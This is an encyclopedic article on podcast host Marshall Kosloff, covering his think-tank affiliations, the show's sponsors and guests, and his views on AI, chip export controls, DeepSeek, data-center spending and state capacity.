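# Marshall Kosloff's interviews on AI policy and the politics of technology

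## Kosloff, The Realignment and the organisations behind it

Marshall Kosloff is an American podcast host and think-tank staff member. Since 2019 he has interviewed politicians, writers, investors and officials about how American politics changed after Donald Trump's victory in 2016. His main show is *The Realignment*, which he started with the journalist Saagar Enjeti. The name refers to a political realignment, a lasting change in the parties that groups of voters and interests support. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Kosloff has occasionally returned to artificial intelligence, usually in terms of military power or competition with China. He mostly asks questions and leaves the arguments to his guests, so his own views on AI take some work to find. His employers and the organisations that have paid for his travel also matter, because several of them have a stake in technology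 policy.

### From Hudson to the Niskanen Center

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington known mainly for foreign policy, launched *The Realignment* in 2019 and made both hosts media fellows. Enjeti already co-hosted *Rising*, a political program on Hill TV. Kosloff had a political science degree from the University of Oregon and had worked as a researcher on the PBS interview program *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*. The institute's launch notice, *Hudson Announces Launch of New Podcast and Media Fellows*, announced a weekly show on national security, economics, technology and the role of government. The show's blurb still lists those four subjects.

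The first guest was J. D. Vance, then a venture capitalist and the author of *Hillbilly Elegy*, now vice president. He and the hosts discussed his skepticism of the technology industry and whether the US had been wrong to let China into the World Trade Organization. Vance argued that Americans should see China as they should have seen Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s, except that China was larger, more ambitious and so more dangerous. The second guest, the conservative columnist George Will, discussed how far government should regulate new technology, among other topics. Vance returned for the premiere of the second season, which Hudson Institute held before a live audience, with Michael Lind, author of *The New Class War*. The hosts also interviewed Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri on Capitol Hill about what Hudson Institute billed as "dramatic political, economic, and technological changes".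 The show was covering China and the power of technology companies well before chatbots became a subject of debate in Washington.

Kosloff has hosted several other podcasts. TechFreedom's *The Realignment* (2021), an interview with him, mentions his podcast *The Deep End*. He also hosted *Arsenal of Democracy*, a Hudson podcast on defense, and hosts *Horns of a Dilemma*, a foreign policy podcast of the Clements Center for National Security at the University of Texas at Austin and the *Texas National Security Review*. He is sometimes interviewed himself. *How to Think About This Political Moment*, a Hidden Forces episode from the run-up to the 2024 election, lists AI regulation among the subjects of its second hour.

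*Hidden Forces* introduced Kosloff as a Hudson media fellow, and in July 2024 the notes to *The Realignment* still described *Arsenal of Democracy* as Hudson's. His fellowship has since ended, and Hudson's page for *The Realignment Ep. 27*, an early interview with the Vox reporter Jane Coaston, now lists both hosts, Enjeti and Kosloff, as former media fellows. By February 2025 Kosloff was a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a centrist Washington think tank, and Lawfare's *Marshall Kosloff* gives him that title. Niskanen Center's *Marshall Kosloff* gives his current title as Director of Special Projects.

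Kosloff works across three programs at Niskanen. The abundance program concerns removing obstacles to building more housing, energy, infrastructure and other scarce goods, and the state capacity program concerns a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The "captured economy" program is named after a book by Brink Lindsey and Steve Teles, both at Niskanen, on how powerful interests enrich themselves and slow growth. Niskanen also has a page for *The Realignment* that lists Kosloff as sole host, but nothing there states that the center pays for the show.

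Kosloff's politics shifted as he changed employers, and he no longer belongs on the right, where a listener who knows the show from its Hudson years would place him. In January 2023 he and Enjeti held a live conference in Washington. Its speakers came largely from the right, including the president of the Heritage Foundation, though a few did not, such as the antitrust campaigner Matt Stoller. That April, Kosloff announced a "Part II" of the show, which would go beyond describing realignments and work out what should be done. In October 2024 he recorded an episode with Teles on why they had both embraced the abundance agenda. In February 2026 he read out his essay "The Missing Liberal Story", which argues that liberalism's most urgent task is to find a story that resonates with voters.

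### Format

Play Podcasts lists 602 episodes of The Realignment from 2020 to spring 2026, about 560 hours in total, with a median length of 58 minutes. Output peaked at 151 episodes in 2022 and has fallen a long way since. Kosloff released sixteen episodes between January and mid-April 2026, closed the season, and returned in late May with episodes that are no longer numbered.

Kosloff conducts most interviews alone, very often with someone who has a new book out. Enjeti regularly appeared in the weekend discussions for paying subscribers, in which the two hosts discussed the news and answered listeners' questions. Everyone else got a short free preview. According to the episode notes from early 2023, subscribers "help us monetize the show". In one of these discussions, in February 2024, the hosts talked about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and whether AI video would kill Hollywood. The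 last discussion in the episode lists is dated 10 November 2024. When Enjeti appeared in January 2025 and March 2026, the notes introduced him like any other guest, as co-host of his own program *Breaking Points*. Directories such as Metacast's *The Realignment* still list both men as hosts.

The format makes it hard to tell who holds which view. Episode descriptions normally follow the pattern "Marshall and" the guest "discuss why" a claim is true, and the claim is usually the thesis of the guest's book. When Kosloff interviewed Mariana Mazzucato about the failures of the consulting industry, for instance, the argument was hers. Descriptions rarely attribute a view to him. One exception, from April 2026, is for an interview about the Biden administration's record and reads "Marshall believes" that better "central casting" would help to illustrate successful governance. The safer sources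 for his own opinions are the episodes he recorded alone, such as a seven-minute reaction to Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race, a longer one after Trump's victory that November, and the 2026 essay. None of these three has a description that mentions AI.

### Sponsors, travel and links

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center technology think tank formerly called the Lincoln Network, has been the show's most visible backer. Show notes from January to April 2023 do not mention it. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Realignment* has no further notes until 26 October 2023, by which time a link to FAI was standard. The link last appears on 17 September 2024, in the notes for an episode with the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna. The link alone would prove little, but the description of a panel discussion on Vance, released on the show's feed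 in July 2024 and reproduced in Play Podcasts' *The Realignment*, calls the show "sponsored by FAI".

FAI also paid for reporting trips, including the show's trip to the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of defense officials and industry, in December 2023. Kosloff recorded five interviews there. His guests were Palantir's chief technology officer, a Palantir co-founder turned investor, the chief executive of Shift (who also runs a defense venture summit), the head of public-sector business at Scale AI, and the chief executive of an autonomous flight company. All five had a commercial interest in the Pentagon buying more new technology. Kosloff also moderated an FAI conversation that month and several panels at the foundation's 2024 conference. The show notes offered listeners a 25% discount on the conference.

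There is little evidence linking FAI to the show after September 2024. One episode, an interview on 10 March 2025 with the former Texas land commissioner George P. Bush, went out under the title "FAI Presents", and Kosloff announced it as the first of a series on Texas. The notes from October 2025 to June 2026 in Metacast's list contain no FAI link. FAI therefore sponsored the show for about a year, perhaps a few months longer depending on when in 2023 the arrangement began. There is no evidence that *The Realignment* is currently an FAI podcast.

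Kosloff's connection to America's Frontier Fund is different, because he went to work there after interviewing its chief executive, Gilman Louie, on 2 November 2023. The fund invests in advanced manufacturing, AI and energy. Kosloff later became an entrepreneur-in-residence there and executive producer of Endless Frontiers, a summit on national competitiveness in Austin. He introduced a podcast of the same name in April 2025. The summit is still "upcoming" in Niskanen's profile of him, so the text may be old, and it is unclear whether he still holds the residency. Nothing suggests that a job was under discussion at the time of the interview, but his later work for the fund is relevant to anyone listening to it now.

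The notes for eight episodes begin with a link to a16z, the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Six of the episodes came out between 12 and 28 March 2024 and two on 2 and 7 May, according to the lists at Play Podcasts. The links look like an advertising campaign because they start abruptly, appear with guests who have nothing to do with the firm (one wrote about falling birth rates, another about nuclear war), and then stop. However, none of the links is labelled as sponsorship, and Kosloff links to outside organisations for other reasons. The notes to his March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, for example, include a job advertisement from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had just announced a fund for abundance and growth. Paid promotion is the more likely explanation for the a16z links, but this is a guess.

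Kosloff's current employer, the Niskanen Center, appears most often in the guest list. Teles, a senior fellow there, appeared at least eleven times between June 2024 and June 2026, for a while in a monthly series. Other guests from the center include Lindsey, its senior vice president, and Geoffrey Kabaservice, who runs its political studies. Kosloff is open about these ties and has used the show to recruit undergraduates for Niskanen's summer institute. But on abundance and state capacity, he is talking with colleagues about a shared project and is less likely to press them than an outsider would be.

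### How often AI comes up

Episode titles and descriptions give a rough measure of how much attention AI has received. The count below includes every numbered episode whose title or description names AI or a particular AI product. It leaves out unnumbered episodes because they mix interviews with previews, repeats and announcements. The episode lists come from Play Podcasts and MyPodcastData and, for the latest period, from Radoxo's *The Realignment*.

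| Period | Episode numbers | Numbered episodes | Naming AI | Guests in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 334–357 | 24 | 2 | Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan; Paul Scharre |
| October 2023–January 2024 | 420–450 | 31 | 3 | Gilman Louie; John Brennan; Heather Jo Richman |
| February–early May 2024 | 451–474 | 24 | 1 | James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman |
| May–early October 2024 | 475–510 | 34 | 0 | none |
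| October 2024–May 2025 | 511–554 | 42 | 1 | John Cassidy |
| December 2025–April 2026 | 587–601 | 15 | 2 | George Dougherty; Brink Lindsey |
| Total | | 170 | 9 | |

Nine of 170 is about 5%. The count leaves out April to October 2023 (episodes 358 to 419) and June to mid-December 2025 (555 to 586) because no complete set of descriptions was available for either period. The first gap matters more because Washington first took up AI regulation seriously during those months, and a cluster of interviews then could raise the share noticeably.

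The nine interviews are unevenly spread, with three within seven weeks at the end of 2023. Between the interview with Stavridis and Ackerman on 21 March 2024 and the one with Cassidy on 15 May 2025, Kosloff released 81 numbered episodes with no mention of AI in their titles or descriptions. The presidential election and his turn to abundance both fell in that period, and the guest list reflects them.

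Counting words in descriptions misses some conversations. The interview on autonomous flight from the Reagan forum never uses the term AI, and neither does the description of a February 2025 episode on the tech right (the investors, founders and writers from the technology industry who moved toward Trump's coalition). Some episodes have a title but no description. Several unnumbered episodes mention AI, including the Sora discussion, the panel on Vance, the interview with Bush (on AI and elections) and one in May 2026 with Representative Josh Harder (on AI's demand for energy). So 5% is a minimum for how often the subject came up. It probably overstates how often Kosloff built an interview around AI, because in several of the nine, including those with Louie, Richman, Cassidy and Lindsey, AI is one item in a list.

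Six of the nine episodes concern defense or rivalry with China: those with Scharre, Louie, Brennan, Richman, Stavridis and Ackerman, and Dougherty. Four of the nine were released while the notes included FAI's link, among them the conversation with Louie and the one with Brennan of Scale AI, which Kosloff recorded on the trip that FAI paid for. Lindsey is a Niskanen colleague. No evidence suggests that a backer chose a question, but these connections help explain whom Kosloff met and invited. His guests were investors, a supplier to the Pentagon, a retired admiral, writers on war and economics, and a think-tank executive. None of the episode descriptions presents a guest as a researcher at a company that trains leading AI models or as someone who works on AI safety.

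## AI as competition with China: chips, DeepSeek and export controls

In late 2023 Kosloff interviewed several guests who wanted the armed forces to adopt commercial technology, including AI, fast enough to deter a war with China. He made his own argument, about chips and what people in Washington had believed about them, on someone else's podcast in February 2025.

### The defense interviews of late 2023

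The first of these interviews was with Gilman Louie, who ran the CIA-funded investment firm In-Q-Tel from 1999 to 2006 and later sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to Milken Institute's *Gilman Louie*. In The Realignment's *How America Can Win the Frontier Technology Renaissance*, he and Kosloff discussed how the US could out-innovate China and what new "playbook" founders, investors and scientists would need. The description also mentions the "peril" of emerging technologies, though the title puts the emphasis on winning.

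A month later Kosloff attended the Reagan National Defense Forum, on the trip that FAI paid for. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, offered the most developed thesis. It starts with the "Last Supper", a 1993 dinner where Pentagon officials told defense executives that budgets would shrink after the Cold War and many of their companies would not survive alone. The Realignment's *From the "Last Supper" to the "First Breakfast"* covers how the mergers that followed left an over-consolidated industry run for financial returns, and why the country needs "founders" like those who built its arsenal in the Second World War.

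Sankar (2025) made the causal claim more precisely in a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Before the Berlin Wall fell, he wrote, only 6% of defense spending went to defense specialists. Chrysler made missiles as well as cars, and General Mills, the cereal company, made artillery and guidance systems. He thought the mergers did harm mainly by cutting military work off from commercial innovation and leaving the government as the sole buyer, and less by reducing competition. China is the reason for urgency in his argument. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), he used the same story in an October 2024 essay to argue that the US was in an undeclared emergency that called for speed and deregulation.

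If Sankar is right, companies like Palantir should get more of the defense budget. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and now runs the venture firm 8VC, addresses that conflict of interest in *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, an essay Kosloff linked in the notes to their interview. Lonsdale argues that technological superiority is essential to defense and that engineers therefore have a duty to take part, especially since China steers many of its best engineers into military work. But he concedes that anyone with money in defense has some incentive to favor confrontation. He wants investors to restrain themselves by promoting technology that deters and leaving war and peace to elected representatives, and he plans to build companies and eventually pass them on to "good hands". The essay proposes no rule to bind less scrupulous investors. In The Realignment's *The Role of Defense Technology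 in a New Era of Conflict*, Kosloff and Lonsdale discussed how technology can deter conflict and how innovators can avoid becoming "cogs" in the old military-industrial complex.

Less is on record about what the other three argued. The title of Mike Slagh's episode is a call for American "civil-military fusion", which echoes China's policy of steering civilian technology toward its armed forces. According to The Realignment's episode list, Slagh and Kosloff discussed what veterans, founders, investors and policymakers could each contribute. John Brennan works for Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI systems to the government. The description of The Realignment's *The AI Future We Were Promised Is Finally Here* (2023) lists AI's effect on warfare and how the US can keep its strategic advantage. In the last interview, released on 19 December, Matthew George of Merlin Labs and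 Kosloff discussed the case for autonomous flight and its possible role in an Indo-Pacific conflict.

None of the forum descriptions mentions that a race for military AI could make war more likely. Kosloff did eventually debate two critics of the defense industry, William Hartung and Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, who argue that runaway military spending draws the US into foreign wars. That was in November 2025. Four months later The Realignment presented Sankar's side again by interviewing Madeline Hart, who wrote a book with him about industrial mobilization as a way to prevent a third world war. By then the idea had official backing. The 2025 Reagan forum held a panel on AI and competitive advantage over China, and the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025) lists Lonsdale alongside a Pentagon under secretary and the admiral in charge of US forces in the Indo-Pacific.

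### Why chips resemble oil

No known episode of *The Realignment* is devoted to chip export controls, so the best source for Kosloff's view is the Lawfare podcast *Chris Miller and Marshall Kosloff on the Abundance Agenda's Implications*, of 11 February 2025. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) questioned both Kosloff and Miller, a Tufts University professor and the author of *Chip War*.

Kosloff began with the 2010s claim that data was the new oil, which he regards as hype. He thinks the phrase suits chips much better, because cars, computers and weapons all need them, which makes them central to both domestic and foreign policy. That reason is not quite enough, since software is everywhere too. Miller had already given a better one, which is that chips, unlike data, can be blockaded much as oil can be embargoed. Factories in Taiwan make almost 99% of the graphics processors (GPUs)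 that AI depends on, so a war there could cut off the supply.

Kosloff concluded from the comparison that the real goal is a limited one, to have enough domestic chipmaking capacity to withstand a crisis over Taiwan. He said the debate had confused this with bringing all chipmaking back to the US, as in the 1960s or 1970s. But he did not say how much capacity would be enough, and Miller's answers suggest that the US was far from having it. Miller called the plant that TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, is building in Arizona "medium size" and far short of what the country would need if it lost access to Taiwan. He also agreed with Rozenshtein that the Taiwanese see such plants as a risk to themselves, because the world has more reason to defend an island it depends on. Taiwan therefore has a motive to limit TSMC's expansion in the US, which Kosloff's plan relies on.

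Miller also discussed the goal on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, with Dan Kim, a former chief economist of the office that ran the CHIPS program. They started from the premise that self-sufficiency is neither affordable nor desirable, which supports Kosloff. But they also discussed why the program's $39 billion was never meant to end American exposure to China or Taiwan, which is hard to reconcile with Kosloff's account of the program's purpose. They asked whether to measure economic security by how long a country needs to recover from a disruption, which would give "enough" a definite meaning.

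### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

Kosloff attributed the alarm to investors' and officials' earlier confidence in American AI. He said they knew that China had the larger navy and that the US was in a poor position to manufacture critical technologies, but "AI leadership was supposed to be the one thing we had." They expected large companies with ample capital to keep the country ahead, and the Stargate data center project was the newest example of that approach. A Chinese model that appeared to match American ones for much less money called into question both the lead and the spending meant to preserve it.

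Rozenshtein was not persuaded. He asked why it would be so dramatic if the American lead had shrunk from two years to one, or to nine months. China has more than a billion people and trains many engineers, and he thought anyone shocked by its progress had been underrating it for twenty years.

Kosloff answered that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, had not changed the military balance overnight either, but had mattered because of the story Americans told about it. He said DeepSeek had similarly removed the assumption behind Washington's discussion of AI, and that this would shape policy debates for several years whatever the engineers concluded. He added that nobody yet knew the long-term implications.

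Miller was surprised mainly that other people were surprised by DeepSeek. He had searched his email and found more than a hundred conversations about the company going back to mid-2024. People in the field knew it as one of China's leading laboratories, with tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs by the best estimates, and he said it was "just not true" that it had trained its latest model with a tiny amount of compute. He didn't find the lower price unusual either, because the cost of AI had been falling by a factor of ten roughly every six months since late 2023. He credited the French company Mistral with starting the price war.

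He also thought that investors had misjudged demand. Reasoning models give better answers the longer they run, so each use takes more compute. Rozenshtein had pointed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Miller agreed, and noted that Nvidia had regained half its losses the following day.

The "tiny compute" story came partly from comparing two figures that measure different things. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underneath R1, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Commentators compared this with the $100 million that Sam Altman of OpenAI had given for GPT-4. TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND,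 explained the difference.

Miller's corrections weaken Kosloff's opening statement that the Chinese seemed to have built an equivalent "for much cheaper", but not his main claim, which is about Washington. If anything, they support that claim, because he was describing the gap between what specialists knew and what officials believed. Kosloff recognized this later in the conversation, when he cited Miller's inbox as proof that Washington should do more of its own thinking about AI and borrow fewer stories about it from others. The day after the podcast came out, *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, a University of California institute's interview with Goodrich (2025), still introduced DeepSeek as "a little-known Chinese company".

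CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejects the Sputnik label and calls R1 "a new chapter" instead, but still presents it as a product made at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs, contrary to what export controls were expected to achieve. Kosloff took nearly the opposite position after Miller had spoken, saying that the shock was real even if the technical story behind it was shaky.

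### How chips got past the controls

Kosloff described two ways around the export controls the Biden administration had imposed in 2022. One was smuggling restricted chips into China, for which he said a market existed, though he was careful not to accuse Nvidia or any particular Chinese company. The other was legal, because Nvidia designed chips that stayed below the limits and were, in his words, "more than good enough" for DeepSeek.

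The second route was possible because the rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the bandwidth and left the processing power largely unchanged to make the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek reported training V3. According to TBPN Digest, regulators knew of the mistake within a month but took a year to fix it. They closed the gap in October 2023, so Kosloff's estimate that it lasted "one to two" years is slightly high.

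Kosloff said that DeepSeek's success called into question a policy that Washington had treated as "a big win". But if DeepSeek trained its model on chips it could buy legally because of a drafting error, its success is evidence that the rule was badly written and little evidence about whether a well-written rule would work. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained on ChinaTalk about an opinion piece that took DeepSeek as proof that export controls don't matter. Kosloff did not go that far. He blamed the drafting and the smuggling, and did not call for an end to the controls.

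Frazier asked whether the Trump administration would abandon the controls or strengthen them, perhaps by building on the "diffusion rule", a Biden measure that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to most of them. Kosloff expected the policy to continue, though with less faith that it could settle the contest. He said the loopholes were closed and smuggling was a matter for law enforcement. Miller predicted more attention to enforcement, which he thought the Biden administration had neglected, partly because it was unwilling to press other countries to help. He wanted to see whether Trump would use leverage against them.

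### What became of the controls

Kosloff was wrong that the loopholes were closed. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the revised rules of October 2023, and was selling it legally in China when he spoke. The H20 has much less processing power than Nvidia's best chips but plenty of memory bandwidth, which makes it well suited to running models. Miller had just explained that reasoning models were shifting demand toward that use.

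Export policy did not stay consistent for long either. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a license. In May it rescinded the diffusion rule. In July it said it would license the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called this "a gift to China" in an interview reproduced by techyes, arguing that China was short of chips but not of power, money or talent. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Behind the Global Race for AI Dominance* describes the administration simply as lifting export controls.

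The government tightened other rules. The former official Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk that it had sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a private letter restricting foreign access to a model itself. The Biden administration had also regulated the export of models, and McGuire noted that Trump's officials were not enforcing those rules even as they introduced their own. Chinese laboratories had also been renting Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Neither Kosloff nor Miller mentioned such rentals in 2025, though a rule aimed at data centers in other countries is close to what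 Miller was hoping for.

Kosloff's forecast was therefore right only in outline. The controls still exist, and few people now describe them as decisive. But he had expected a stable policy with humbler rhetoric, and instead the government reversed itself repeatedly and took a share of the revenue from sales it had previously banned. These reversals also bear on his Sputnik comparison. Within a year of the satellite's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed a law to fund science education, whereas six months after R1's release the administration was preparing to allow more chip sales to China. DeepSeek changed how Washington talked about AI, but it is harder to find a policy that resulted from it.

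The evidence on hardware is fairly favorable to the view that the export controls have worked. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it fits McGuire's argument in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas chips entirely.

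China's best models are some months behind the strongest American ones, a much smaller gap than in hardware. Critics of the export controls can point to this, but defenders reply that the right comparison is with a China that had been free to buy chips. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former Biden official who now works at Anthropic, argues that China already has the talent and the energy, and that the race would be much tighter if it also had the chips. He dismisses the hope of keeping the country dependent on American products because, he says, China usually buys a technology only until it can make its own. His argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. The disagreement continues, to judge by the title of a 2026 CFR podcast with McGuire as guest, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates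 + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

### Taiwan, Doshi and China's "engineering state"

On his own show, Kosloff has discussed China mostly in terms of war and industry, with less attention to AI. In the spring of 2024 he interviewed Dmitri Alperovitch, who believes that Xi Jinping is preparing to invade Taiwan this decade. In the same season, Admiral James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman discussed *2054*, their novel about how AI and biotechnology could reshape world politics. A year later, according to The Realignment, Edward Fishman, who wrote a book on economic warfare, discussed whether observers had initially overstated the effect of sanctions on Russia and whether similar measures could deter China from attacking Taiwan. Kosloff had made a similar complaint about chip controls the month before, saying that Washington had declared success too early.

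Kosloff's conversation with Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, was released on 22 April 2025. It was the first episode of *Endless Frontiers*, the podcast of the Austin summit that Kosloff helped to produce. They discussed American strengths and weaknesses relative to China, reindustrialization, defense reform, and how far a country's competitiveness depends on its position relative to China. In an interview with ChinaTalk that month, Doshi started from the view that a country has to measure itself against its competitor before it can choose a strategy, then argued for working with allies to match China's scale. The description of the *Endless Frontiers* episode does not mention AI or report what either man concluded about the limits of the comparison with China.

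That summer, Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover History Lab, explained the rivalry differently. In The Realignment's *China's Engineering State, America's Lawyerly Society*, he and Kosloff contrasted China, which has built megaprojects, with America, where attempts at high-speed rail and industrial policy have stalled. They also discussed the drawbacks of top-down control and whether the two countries were in a cold war. In May 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi, Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution explained how the US could deter an invasion of Taiwan in 2027. Kosloff had earlier based his case for domestic chipmaking on the danger of such an invasion.

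### Both sides on TikTok

In April 2024 Kosloff interviewed guests on opposing sides of another dispute over Chinese technology, in separate episodes. The House had just passed a bill to ban TikTok in the US unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. On 2 April he interviewed Adam Klein, a former chairman of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, who supported a forced sale. His main argument was that the US already limits foreign ownership of radio stations and could treat a social media app the same way without violating the Constitution.

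Two days later The Realignment released an episode with two opponents of the bill. In the first part, the journalist Taylor Lorenz discussed her work on people who make their living online, then argued against the bill. In the second, Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued that the bill as written violated the First Amendment. The episode ran almost two hours, compared with one hour for Klein's. Kosloff's own position is not clear from either episode's description. The bill became law later that month, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, which settled the constitutional question in Klein's favor.

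## AI in the physical economy: data centers, government capacity and jobs

Most of what Kosloff himself has said about data centers comes from the second half of the February 2025 Lawfare podcast. He treats them mainly as a construction problem, because AI companies had begun very large building projects and the US had a poor recent record of finishing such projects. He has left most of the arguing about jobs to guests.

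### Stargate and the highway comparison

In the first week of Trump's second term, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment group MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers in the US. Miller compared the sum with the $80 billion that Microsoft and the $65 billion that Meta planned to spend on data centers that year alone. Given those figures, Rozenshtein wondered whether Stargate was anything new. Miller thought it was part of something new, because technology companies had needed little capital until about two years earlier, and because OpenAI was now building largely without Microsoft.

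Kosloff was more interested in where the money came from. Microsoft could pay for data centers out of its own "war chest", but he saw Stargate as a sign that outside investors would also fund heavy infrastructure, which had not been the pattern in Silicon Valley from the 1990s to the 2010s. He warned against relying on the headline figure, because about $100 billion was "ready to go" and the partners still had to raise hundreds of billions more.

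Later spending supports Kosloff on the direction. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* put combined capital expenditure by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $241 billion in 2024 and gave a 75% chance that Big Tech would pass $500 billion in 2026. By February 2026, according to Shift Key's *Data Centers Are Creating a New Kind of Battery Monster* (2026), a handful of companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, more than Stargate promised over several years. These figures don't separate outside capital from the companies' own profits, so Kosloff's narrower point remains open.

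Rozenshtein then asked how long any of this would last. A $100 billion highway stays useful for a long time with maintenance. Many of the companies that laid fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s went bankrupt because they had overestimated demand, but their cable now carries fast home internet. Data centers age much faster. Miller said the building and its power supply last for a while, but companies generally write off the chips over about five years and then regard them as more or less worthless. If they spread the loss evenly, $50 billion of chips would have to bring in $10 billion a year to cover their own cost, before electricity, staff or any profit.

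Kosloff took up the comparison because it affects policy. In his view, companies' case to Washington blurs the difference between a data center and a public work such as a highway, although a data center has to make money and goes out of date. He also argued that nobody during the fiber boom of the 1990s said the country needed fiber to survive geopolitically, though he then conceded that some people probably had. Delays in laying fiber did not harm national security, but officials now treat the private bet on AI as a security matter.

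He said only that there were "a lot of warning signs". The fiber example suggests the danger might be that demand for AI arrives years late. If it comes five years late, most of the chips will have lost their value by then, and the public will be left with much less than it got from the fiber bust. A government that has called data centers vital to national security may also find it hard to let their owners fail.

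### Passing a law is not the accomplishment

Frazier asked what it would take to spend Stargate's money as intended and on time. Kosloff answered by criticizing how Washington handled industrial policy under Biden. He said officials announced tens of billions of dollars for chips and hundreds of billions for clean energy and electric vehicle charging stations across the country, then treated the announcement as the achievement. He thinks Silicon Valley understands that a startup that raises $100 million in its Series A, an early round of investment, has only gained a chance to reach a Series B. If it then does badly, it may have to accept a "down round" at a lower valuation. He wanted officials to ask how many chargers they had built, and on what timeline.

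A week later he discussed the chargers with Marc Dunkelman, who wrote *Why Nothing Works*. The Realignment describes their subject as the "limited impact and political failure" of the Biden policy.

The comparison with startups is slightly generous to Silicon Valley, since founders also celebrate funding rounds. The stronger point is that investors can refuse the next round, while a federal program that already has its money faces no such check until an election, and perhaps not even then. The test also seems at odds with Kosloff's reading of Stargate, where he had said that the arrival of outside capital was what "really matters". The two views are consistent if capital shows where an industry is heading without proving that it will get there, which is roughly how he put it.

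Kosloff's most detailed example was TSMC's plant in Arizona. He thought it was too early to call the plant a failure, because nobody could have expected finished factories a year or two after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act. He described the act as a political project as well as an industrial one. The Biden administration wanted to show that government could steer industry after four decades of deference to markets, and it attached other aims to the money, such as union participation and on-site daycare. Kosloff said people disagreed about whether these aims had caused delays, but he still concluded that American liberalism is "trying to do too many things at once".

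The dispute he left unsettled is weak support for such a large conclusion, and Miller explained the problems in American chipmaking differently. Intel, like General Electric and Boeing, had to satisfy shareholders every quarter, and for years it invested too little and avoided technical risks. Miller thought this was why the US had offered incentives to TSMC and Samsung as well as to American companies. Simpler grant conditions might speed up a factory in Arizona, but they would not have corrected Intel's underinvestment or its avoidance of technical risk.

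### State capacity, abundance and the left's reply

Kosloff joins two movements that he regards as "very separate". The abundance agenda identifies what is scarce, and he listed data centers and compute first, then housing and energy. The state capacity movement asks whether government can do anything about that scarcity. He gave the example of the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed before anyone had established that the government could launch a working website for it. Tech Policy Podcast's *The Abundance Agenda*, another interview with him, covers energy and defense procurement as part of the same agenda.

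In an earlier episode of Kosloff's show, Jennifer Pahlka and Andrew Greenway, who wrote a Niskanen paper on state capacity, discussed late navy ships and 17-year approvals for "fast-tracked" power projects. A data center would go through three generations of chips in that time. Kosloff's employer, Niskanen, has a stake in these ideas. Lindsey (2025), in *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles*, quotes *The Atlantic*'s description of Niskanen as "the closest thing to an institutional home for the abundance agenda".

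Critics on the left find state capacity easier to accept than the rest of the abundance agenda. Elizabeth Wilkins runs the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and previously worked at Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission. In The Realignment's *Abundance and the Left, Antitrust, & the Future of State Capacity* (2025), she agreed with Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* on the need for a more capable state. She and Kosloff also discussed why the left had criticized the agenda, and why small, tangible wins such as bans on junk fees and non-compete clauses matter as much as big laws. Such bans would pass Kosloff's test because people notice the result, but they require no construction.

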